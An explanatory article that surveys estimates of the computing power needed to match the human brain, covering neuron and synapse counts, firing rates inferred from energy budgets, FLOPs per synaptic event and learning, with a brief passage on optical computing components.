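# Hardware to match the human brain: estimates from neuron and synapse counts, and the case for optical computing

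## What it means for hardware to match the human brain

Since the 1980s, computer scientists, neuroscientists and a few philosophers have tried to work out how powerful a computer must be to do what a human brain does. Most answer in operations per second, and the published estimates run from about 10^12 to beyond 10^21. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14, while the philosopher Paul Thagard got 10^21 in 2002 by treating proteins as the brain's processors. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected both figures and more than twenty others for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Estimates for simulating finer biological detail are higher still. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies AI forecasting, puts the top of the published range at 10^28, and the neuroscientist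 Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would need about 4×10^29.

The low figure, 10^12, and the high figure, 10^21, differ by a factor of a billion. If the low figure is right, a single V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and runs at 10^14, has the raw speed of a hundred brains. If the high figure is right, matching one brain takes nearly 600 copies of El Capitan, a supercomputer that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists at 1.74×10^18.

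Some of this gap reflects ignorance about the brain, but a good deal of it comes from people counting different things. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count chemical events, such as the breaking of a bond or the release of a signalling molecule, and get 10^20 to 10^22 per second for the cells of one human body. At most a few percent of those events are part of the firing of neurons and synapses. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that neurons fire as fast as their biology permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and gets 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 operations per second. Comparing these estimates requires knowing what each author counted as an operation and what the operations were supposed to achieve.

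### How a neuron signals

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals away. The axon splits near its end, and each of its branches meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a gap about 20 nanometres wide.

Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms, or ions, inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike, and a neuron that produces one is said to fire. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it opens more channels and lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitters,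 molecules that drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. This opens ion channels and changes that neuron's voltage. One spike arriving at one synapse is called a synaptic event, the unit used in most estimates of the brain's computing power.

Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron. A synapse's weight is the expected change in that neuron's voltage when a spike arrives through the synapse, positive if the synapse excites the neuron and negative if it inhibits it. Weights change with the past activity of the cells on both sides, and neuroscientists think these changes underlie much of learning and memory.

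Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex typically receive on the order of 8,000 excitatory inputs, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, so a single synapse rarely settles anything. In the textbook picture the neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is large enough. Write x_i = 1 if a spike has just arrived at synapse i and 0 if not, w_i for that synapse's weight, and θ for the threshold. The neuron fires when

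w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n ≥ θ.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in the 1940s that networks of such units can carry out basic logic, and today's artificial neural networks descend from this idea. But the units leave out much of what real neurons do. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, review evidence that dendrites do far more than pass signals along. Two inputs that would each have little effect alone can set off a local spike much larger than their sum if they reach the same stretch of dendrite together. Estimators' main disagreements include how much of this behaviour a computer has to reproduce.

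### FLOPs, and computing with light

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, represents a number as a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Researchers use this unit because calculations like the weighted sum above consist of these operations. Each input takes one multiplication and one addition, a pair engineers call a multiply-accumulate, so summing 8,000 inputs once takes about 16,000 FLOPs.

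A FLOP/s figure for the brain is a translation, since neurons do not handle floating-point numbers. Carlsmith's estimates require only that enough FLOPs could do the brain's work, and he says explicitly that the brain need not contain anything resembling a FLOP.

Ordinary chips perform this arithmetic with electronic switches. Some engineers want to use light to carry signals between processors or to do the arithmetic itself. In their designs, narrow channels called waveguides carry light along fixed paths on a chip. Modulators write data onto the light by changing its brightness or its phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. Overlapping light waves interfere, reinforcing each other when in step and canceling when out of step. Photodetectors convert light into an electric current proportional to its intensity.

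*LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a common type of modulator that splits a beam between two waveguides, uses an electrical signal to shift the relative phase of the two halves, and recombines them so that they interfere. The signal thus controls the brightness of the output. *Photonic integrated circuits for astronomy* (2026) notes that photodetectors usually register only intensity, so a machine that keeps information in the phase of light needs interference to turn it into brightness before a detector can read it.

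### Four meanings of "match"

Carlsmith expected phrases like "the brain's FLOP/s" to have an agreed meaning, but he came to think that people use them for several different ideas and switch between these without noticing. He sorts the ideas into four groups.

In the simplest sense, and probably the one most people intend, a machine matches the brain if it can turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, by any method. Carlsmith's examples of such tasks include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The definition doesn't cover consciousness or personal identity, unless one thinks they consist only of inputs and outputs. But the minimum FLOP/s needed depends on the most efficient possible algorithm, and nobody knows what that is.

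Matching the human brain could mean performing the same tasks in a brain-like way. This requirement narrows the range of qualifying systems and makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it leaves open how close the resemblance must be. A program could preserve the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres and do everything inside them in a way unlike the brain. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game "the way the 6502 does it", a programmer might imitate every transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the chip's overall design. Each choice requires a different amount of computation, and nothing about the chip makes one of them the correct choice.

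He also proposes a useful check on any such definition: applying it to an ordinary computer to see whether it gives the computer's actual speed. A definition that requires imitating every transistor fails this check, because simulating a V100 at that level would take many more FLOP/s than the 10^14 the chip performs. Estimates based on simulating the brain cell by cell or molecule by molecule could be too high for the same reason.

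Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation gets the same outputs by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but it would most likely make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or would report that it was missing. The definition doesn't specify the level of detail, which determines how much hardware an emulation needs.

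One way to define matching the brain is by how many FLOP/s a system would need if it had to come out of a particular process, such as present-day machine learning or something resembling evolution. This definition leaves out very efficient programs that might exist in principle but be impossible to discover. Within this approach, Carlsmith prefers to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do the brain's tasks will use, because that bears most directly on when such systems will appear. He thinks the best evidence comes from functional estimates, which take the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain with existing software and scale it up. But the answer also depends on which training methods produce which abilities, and neuroscience provides little evidence about that.

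People also ask how many operations per second the brain performs, as they might of a laptop. The answer depends on what counts as an operation. The brain opens and closes many more ion channels each second than it has synaptic events, and anyone who counts one of these has to justify the choice. A more careful question is how many FLOP/s would suffice for any useful task the machine could be programmed to do. For a V100, the answer is 10^14, as it should be. For a brain, it is unclear what programming would mean. Teaching a person through speech and books seems to qualify, but rewiring the synapses one by one might amount to building a different device.

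The first meaning is the one that matters when deciding whether a given machine is big enough. But most of the available evidence comes from studying how the brain works, which is closer to the second meaning.

### Why brain evidence shows what is enough

Carlsmith connects the two with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge over its river and knows of only one earlier bridge across it. If the old bridge is brick, the builders can count the bricks. If it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. If they conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, they know the minimum is at most 100,000, but not how much lower it might be, because they have studied only one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer.

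In the bridge analogy, the brain is the steel bridge. Evolution built it from cells that must grow, feed themselves and fit inside a skull, and it could not scrap the design and start again. An engineer without those constraints might manage with much less computation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, thought the savings might be small for at least some tasks, where he expected the brain to use most of its resources at close to maximum efficiency. Carlsmith did not investigate this, but if Christiano is right, brain-based estimates are a better guide to the minimum computation needed than the analogy suggests.

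The analogy has a weak point in the other direction too. "Enough" holds only if the builders converted steel into bricks correctly, and nobody has yet shown that they can do the equivalent for brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models with simulated bodies reproduced specific behaviours, but this is still well short of simulating the whole animal. The obstacle may be a lack of data about the neurons rather than a lack of computing power. Even so, there is some reason to doubt a conversion for the human brain that nobody has checked on 302 neurons.

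### Running a system and training it

Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s describe the hardware needed to run a finished system. Creating that system takes additional computation. In machine learning, a computer repeatedly runs a model on examples or practice problems and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. This can produce software that no one knew how to write by hand. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that labels images. It needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a system from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, trained on nearly five million games against itself.

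Running compute is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training compute as a total, in FLOPs, which often causes confusion. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough, performs about 3×10^22 FLOPs in a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from that yearly figure to set the compute needed to run a system that automates the hardest human tasks. It then raises the figure to 10^24, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient, and allows two orders of magnitude of error on either side. It treats training compute as a separate quantity.

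Brain emulation has its own form of training, in which researchers must fit a model's parameters to recordings of real neurons before they can run it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the compute needed to run the model, because the compute needed to fit it varies too much with the model, data and method for a general estimate to be reliable.

FLOP/s also don't measure memory or communication. Carlsmith assumes that a machine has enough of both to keep its arithmetic units busy. That is a generous assumption for simulations of mammalian brains, where Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, rather than raw processing power.

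## How many neurons and synapses there are, and how often they signal

Estimators calculate the number of synaptic events per second by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so estimators often multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. The figures for neurons, synapses per neuron and firing rate all come from few measurements. The best-known neuron count is based on four brains, and a standard synapse count is based on five.

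### Counting neurons

Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) recount in *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* that for half a century, the accepted figures for the human brain were about 100 billion neurons and a trillion glial cells, which support the neurons. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, looked for experiments behind these numbers and found none. Anatomists usually count cells in small samples of thinly sliced tissue and extrapolate, using methods called stereology. These methods work well where cells are spread fairly evenly, but the density of neurons varies enormously between parts of the brain.

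Azevedo and colleagues avoided the problem by destroying the tissue's structure. They preserved each brain in fixative, separated the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex from the remaining regions, and ground up each part in a detergent that dissolves cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spread the nuclei evenly, so that a small sample could stand for all of it. The researchers then stained the DNA with a fluorescent dye and counted the nuclei in a known volume under a microscope. To tell neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample. The number of neurons in each part is then

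neurons = (nuclei per millilitre) × (millilitres of suspension) × (fraction of nuclei with NeuN).

Each brain took four to six weeks to process. The four brains came from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had shown no cognitive impairment. They averaged 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. About 69 billion of these were in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex had 16.3 billion, and all the other regions together had under 1% of the total. The method misses a few types of neuron that lack NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but the team judged these too few to matter. The team also left out the medulla, at the base of the brain.

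The split between cerebellum and cortex matters more for hardware estimates than the total does. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only a few inputs each, so an average taken from the cortex doesn't apply to them. AI Impacts found such an average misapplied on Wikipedia, which gave 7,000 synapses per neuron for the whole brain, although the source's figure was for the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Multiplying 7,000 by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 6×10^14 synapses, while multiplying it by the 20 billion neocortical neurons in the original source gives 1.4×10^14.

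The 86 billion figure is an average from four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) questions how much can be learned about men in general from so few brains, even if the counting method is sound. From the published mean, standard deviation and range, he worked out the four counts as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a multiplier that is larger for smaller samples. With four brains, t is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 8.1/2, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

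Goriely then compared these brains with five from women aged 71 to 84, whose neurons Roberto Lent's laboratory had counted by the same technique in 2013. The women's brains had between 62 and 72 billion neurons, averaging 67 billion (confidence interval roughly 61 to 73 billion). The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up in proportion to mass would give 79 billion, but the heavier brains among the five did not have more neurons. Goriely also considered sex, age and undetected errors in the procedure, and found no clear explanation for the difference.

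Lent, who had also worked on the 2009 study, defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how difficult it is to study post-mortem human brains, though he too recommended using such estimates cautiously. In his own reply, Christopher von Bartheld conceded that no single number fits every brain but thought rough estimates and ranges were still justified, according to a blog post on the dispute, Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). Goriely seems right about the statistics, since only data from more brains can narrow the interval. For sizing a computer, though, the disputed range of 61 to 99 billion neurons spans only a factor of 1.6.

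Cortical counts vary a little more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each, some people had at least twice as many as others. Stereology and the dissolving method can also disagree widely. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) explains that stereologists have reported more cortical neurons in whales than in humans, while the dissolving method predicts a few billion at most, based on related land mammals. The human counts don't show a disagreement that large.

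### Counting synapses

Researchers can't count synapses by dissolving the tissue, because the detergent destroys the membranes that form them. The gap between the two cells at a synapse is also too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to show, at about a tenth of the width of the finest detail it can resolve. Researchers therefore use electron microscopes, which need extremely thin slices and cover very little tissue at a time.

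Counting the synapses visible in each slice of tissue overcounts large synapses, because they run through more slices than small ones. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the cerebral cortex*, DeFelipe, Marco and colleagues compared two standard corrections on the same human tissue. One divides the number of synapses per unit area by their average size. The other, the disector, uses pairs of slices and counts only the synapses that appear in one slice but not in its partner, so that each synapse is counted once. The density is then Q/(a × h), where Q is the number of synapses counted, a is the area examined and h is the distance between the slices.

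*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimated synapse numbers in five young men by using the disector to measure density in blocks from each of the four main regions of the neocortex, then multiplying by the regions' volumes. The average was 1.64×10^14 synapses, with a standard deviation between brains of 17%. Sampling imprecision accounted for 66% of the total variance, even with eight blocks per brain.

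Human brains usually reach the laboratory some time after death, so the team also tested whether synapses disappear before then. They kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in mortuary-like conditions. After two days, synapse density had fallen by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Five animals are too few to rule out a somewhat larger loss, but decay seems unlikely to change the total by a large factor.

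*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives about 1.5×10^14 synapses for the neocortex. It summarises stereological work on the human brain, so it is probably not an independent check on the 2001 count. Other figures are harder to trace. AI Impacts quotes one source that gives only 6×10^13 synapses for the cerebral cortex. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives 3.6×10^14 in its entry *Number of synapses in cortex*. That figure is based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but the entry notes that the paper cited for the 29,800 doesn't contain it.

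The number of synapses also depends on age. According to *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, density peaks between ages one and two, at about 50% above the adult average, and declines until about 16. The estimates used for hardware are for adults.

### A check from one cubic millimetre

In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a much more complete count of a much smaller piece of brain, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues). They cut 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, photographed every slice and used machine learning to find the synapses. Imaging alone took 326 days, according to *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024). At that pace one microscope would need some 400,000 years to image the whole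 cortex.

The software found 149.9 million synapses. People checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. After correcting for these errors and for misclassified synapses, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that there were 152.8 million synapses, or about 1.46×10^8 per cubic millimetre.

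Scaling this up requires the volume of the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of the synapses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a surface area of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, which gives 475,000 cubic millimetres. The brains that Azevedo and colleagues dissected suggest a higher figure. They averaged 1,509 grams, of which cortical grey matter made up 42%, or 634 grams, and at roughly one gram per cubic centimetre that is 634,000 cubic millimetres. Lennie also gives a synapse density from older studies, 7×10^8 per cubic millimetre, nearly five times the density in the new sample. The four possible products are:

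| Synapses per mm³ | Cortex of 475,000 mm³ | Cortex of 634,000 mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46×10^8 (Shapson-Coe and colleagues) | 6.9×10^13 | 9.2×10^13 |
| 7×10^8 (Lennie) | 3.3×10^14 | 4.4×10^14 |

The low figures are probably underestimates. The sample came from a single patient, a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, and although it looked normal under a light microscope, the team could not exclude subtle effects of the disease or its treatment. Its neuron density was also low. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a third fewer than an earlier estimate for the same area, and *Of mice and men* gives 25,700 for human temporal cortex. At the sample's density, the whole cortex would have 8 to 10 billion neurons, compared with the 16.3 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted.

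Scaling by neurons instead of volume avoids this problem. The sample had 16,000 neurons and about 9,500 synapses per neuron. Multiplying 9,500 by the cortex's 16.3 billion neurons gives 1.6×10^14 synapses, almost exactly the 2001 estimate. Both inputs are uncertain, so the agreement is partly luck, but the two estimates come from different methods and different brains.

Estimates for the whole brain usually range from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The cortex alone roughly accounts for the low end, but the high end is hard to justify. In the brains that Azevedo and colleagues studied, the cerebellum and the remaining regions together weighed 272 grams. Even at Lennie's density throughout, they would add only about 2×10^14 synapses, bringing the highest total to a little over 6×10^14. For the total to reach 10^15, cerebellar tissue would have to be far denser in synapses than the cortex, so 10^15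 looks more like a generous upper limit than a measurement.

### How often neurons fire

Electrodes record a neuron's spikes directly, but they can overstate the average firing rate because they reveal a neuron only when it fires, so experimenters can miss silent neurons without knowing they are there. Lennie mentions unpublished recordings from 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques, which averaged 3 spikes per second while the animals viewed a uniform field of light. He thought that spontaneously active neurons like these were probably heavily overrepresented in most studies.

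His own estimate avoids electrodes altogether. Every spike lets ions across the membrane, and the neuron spends energy pumping them back. If one knows how much energy the cortex has available for this and how much a single spike costs, division gives the average number of spikes. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, and Lennie did the accounting in ATP molecules:

1. Brain scans show that human cortex burns about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, 475 grams of cortex produce 3.4×10^21 ATP per minute.
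2. Drugs that stop the ion pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps get 1.7×10^21.
3. Neurons and glia need about 1.3×10^21 of this just to maintain their resting voltages. That leaves 3.9×10^20 for spikes.
4. Pumping the ions back after one spike, including those that cross at the synapses it reaches, costs about 2.2×10^9 ATP.
5. Dividing by this cost, by 1.9×10^10 neurons and by 60 seconds gives 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

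An average cortical neuron would then fire about once every six seconds, but rates differ greatly between neurons. In monkeys performing tasks, single cells can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal and calculated that the energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to signal this strongly at any moment, with all the others silent.

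The third step is the weak point because it subtracts one large uncertain number from another. If the pumps used 60% of the energy instead of 50%, the remainder would nearly double, and the firing rate would rise to about 0.3 spikes per second. Lennie also extrapolated the energy per spike from an analysis of rat neurons by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, adjusting for the longer fibres and more numerous synapses of human cells. To test the result, he set several parameters at once to relatively extreme values that reduce the energy per spike or increase the energy available, and got 0.94 spikes per second. AI Impacts concludes from his analysis that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

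Visual cortex gives some idea of how high the rate goes in a busy region. Its glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering display. The extra energy would support 0.8 spikes per second if its neurons were silent in the dark, or 5 if they were already firing at 3 per second, as in the macaque recordings. Lennie considered the lower figure more probable, and thought no other part of the cortex was likely to have a larger share of its neurons active at once.

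Carlsmith adopts an average of 0.1 to 1 Hz, a range that includes both of Lennie's figures. Older estimates of the brain's computing power used 10 to 200 Hz. Those rates are realistic for a neuron that is responding strongly, but as averages they would require too much energy. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses. Extending his calculation to 200 Hz gives about fourteen times the body's normal consumption, so his assumptions would have to be very far off for the older figures to be right.

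The firing rate is the least certain of the three quantities. The disputed neuron counts differ by less than a factor of two, and the cortical synapse counts by a factor of about six. Lennie's best and extreme cases for the firing rate also differ by a factor of six, but he inferred them from an energy model, and nobody has checked them by recording from a representative sample of human neurons. His estimate also covers only the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons.

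Errors in the synapse count and the firing rate are also linked, because in Lennie's model about half the energy for a spike is used at the synapses it reaches. He assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron. With 7,000, and nothing else changed, each spike would use less energy, so the same energy supply would support a firing rate of about 0.24 spikes per second instead of 0.16. Synaptic events per second would therefore fall by only about 40%, even though the number of synapses falls by 60%.

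## Turning synapse counts into operations per second

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power come from a single multiplication:

operations per second = synapses × firing rate × operations per synaptic event.

The first two terms give the number of synaptic events per second, and the third turns those events into arithmetic. Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. His low end is

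10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s,

and his high end is

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The two results differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from the synapse count, one from the firing rate, and two from the number of FLOPs per event. Middle values of about 3×10^14 synapses, 0.3 Hz and 10 FLOPs per event give roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

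The highest estimates require a brain with both a very large number of synapses and a fairly high firing rate, which would use a lot of energy. Lennie's energy budget for the cortex implies about 5×10^13 synaptic events per second (1.9×10^10 neurons × 17,500 synapses per neuron × 0.16 spikes per second). His extreme case of 0.94 spikes per second gives 3×10^14 if the number of synapses stays the same. At 100 FLOPs per event, that is 3×10^16 FLOP/s. The rest of the brain would add to this, but most of its neurons are granule cells with few inputs each, so 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain looks high.

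### What one synaptic event costs

In the textbook model, a program can handle an arriving spike by adding the synapse's weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

Artificial neural networks do multiply, because their units send graded numbers instead of spikes. Each connection then takes a multiply-accumulate, or two FLOPs. But researchers usually liken the graded number to a firing rate, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. The two FLOPs therefore cover several spikes, which works out to less than two FLOPs for each spike arriving at a synapse.

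The arithmetic can also be fairly low-precision. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits per number would be enough, compared with 32 for a standard floating-point number. He cites estimates of 6 to 7 bits for the precision of a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse, and some researchers think certain synapses have only two distinguishable strengths.

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for features of synapses that a single addition leaves out. Neurotransmitter opens ion channels that soon close again, so the synapse's conductance (how easily ions flow through it) rises and then falls. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart reinforce each other only if the effect of the first hasn't worn off, so the timing of this rise and fall can determine whether the neuron fires. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar treated the synapse as a filter that turns each spike into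 a 20-millisecond response, and estimated that this takes at least 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise conductances with little computation or leave them out.

If all the synapses on a neuron have the same time course and their effects simply add up, a program can summarise them by adding each arriving weight to one total and letting that total decay. It then needs one decay calculation per neuron instead of one per synapse, and the computation per event falls back towards one FLOP. This doesn't work for receptors that also respond to the neuron's voltage, because the effect of one input then depends on the others.

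Synapses are also unreliable. A spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter less than 10% of the time at some release sites and more than 90% of the time at others. Simulating this randomness requires a random draw from a simple distribution, which Christiano expected to take little compute, and many neural network models omit the randomness altogether. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain controls it in more complicated ways. Carlsmith chose his figure of 100 FLOPs, without a measurement to support it, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave a margin for such possibilities.

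### What learning adds

A machine that matched the brain would have to learn new tasks as well as perform familiar ones. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation several candidate methods would need.

The simplest are Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes combined with a reward signal. One update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce them. This requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Researchers dispute whether neurons could do anything like this, but three of Carlsmith's experts favoured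 estimates of about this size.

Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more computationally demanding model in 2016 to deal with a conflict between learning and remembering. Synapses that change easily soon overwrite old memories, while synapses that resist change can't form new ones. They therefore gave each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times the computation of a model with one number per synapse. The upper figure may be too high, because a later AI system with 30 extra variables per synapse took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

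Some machine-learning methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and the computation they need grows much faster than the size of the network. If the brain used one of these methods, 100 FLOPs per event would be far too few. Christiano thought this extremely implausible given the brain's physiology, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could work.

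Slow changes add little to the operations per second, however complicated they are. One study of adult mice found that 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If human synapses turned over at 5% every two weeks, a brain with 10^15 of them would replace about 40 million per second. Even if each replacement took a million FLOPs, the total would be only 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

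Fast changes in synapses are harder to dismiss. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for only a few hundred milliseconds, and one form of learning depends on the relative timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds. A synapse may also have to keep track of internal chemical quantities long before its weight visibly changes. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses.

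Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, the same as for transmission. He also allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for deciding when each neuron fires. Each of the three has the same range, so their sum is 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. He keeps 10^13 to 10^17 as the overall range because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to mean much.

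### Whether a silent synapse costs anything

These figures depend on charging nothing for a synapse while no spike is arriving. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, a synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds. In a simulation with time-steps of one millisecond, it is therefore idle for at least 999 steps in every 1,000. A program that updates every synapse at every step regardless has to perform

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second.

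At one FLOP per update, this estimate is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which starts where Carlsmith's range ends. At ten FLOPs per update, it is 10^18 to 10^19. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain and gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that this figure doesn't fit their method, since 10^15 components at 10 FLOPs per millisecond step come to 10^19 FLOP/s.

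For simple synapses, it is realistic to count operations only when a spike arrives. A cortical simulator that IBM researchers described in 2009 updates each neuron at every time step, but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This works even if the synapse's state decays between spikes. If the state decays exponentially with time constant τ, the program can wait until the next spike arrives, t milliseconds later, and multiply the old value by e^(−t/τ) once.

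This doesn't work where a synapse responds to something that keeps changing between spikes, such as the voltage of the receiving neuron. Electrical synapses, through which ions flow directly from one neuron into another, are an example. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith suggested modelling them as connections that update at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps and an average firing rate of 1 Hz, each electrical synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary ones. Electrical synapses are rarer, but they would have to be about a thousand times rarer to avoid dominating the total.

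Some circuits may also need shorter time steps. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and updating every human synapse every ten microseconds would require 10^19 to 10^20 updates per second. Carlsmith thinks such cases may be too rare to affect the total much.

Today's hardware often can't save work by skipping idle synapses. Many chips carry out multiplications by zero like any others, and the chipmaker Cerebras has estimated that 50 to 98% of multiplications on such hardware are wasted. Carlsmith sees this as an engineering problem and assumes a machine that can skip the idle work. For a machine that can't, 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second is a more realistic starting point.

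### Earlier estimates from the same formula

People have used this formula since at least the 1980s. Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) multiplies 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) assumes 100 impulses per second and counts each signal as 5 bits. Carlsmith quotes similar calculations by the engineer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and the physicist Max Tegmark.

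| Estimate | Synapses | Firing rate (Hz) | Synaptic events per second | Operations per event | Published total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^17 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 | 1/64 | 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5×10^16 | 5 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2×10^16 | 1 | 2×10^16 |
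| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 1.2×10^15 | 50 | 6×10^16 |
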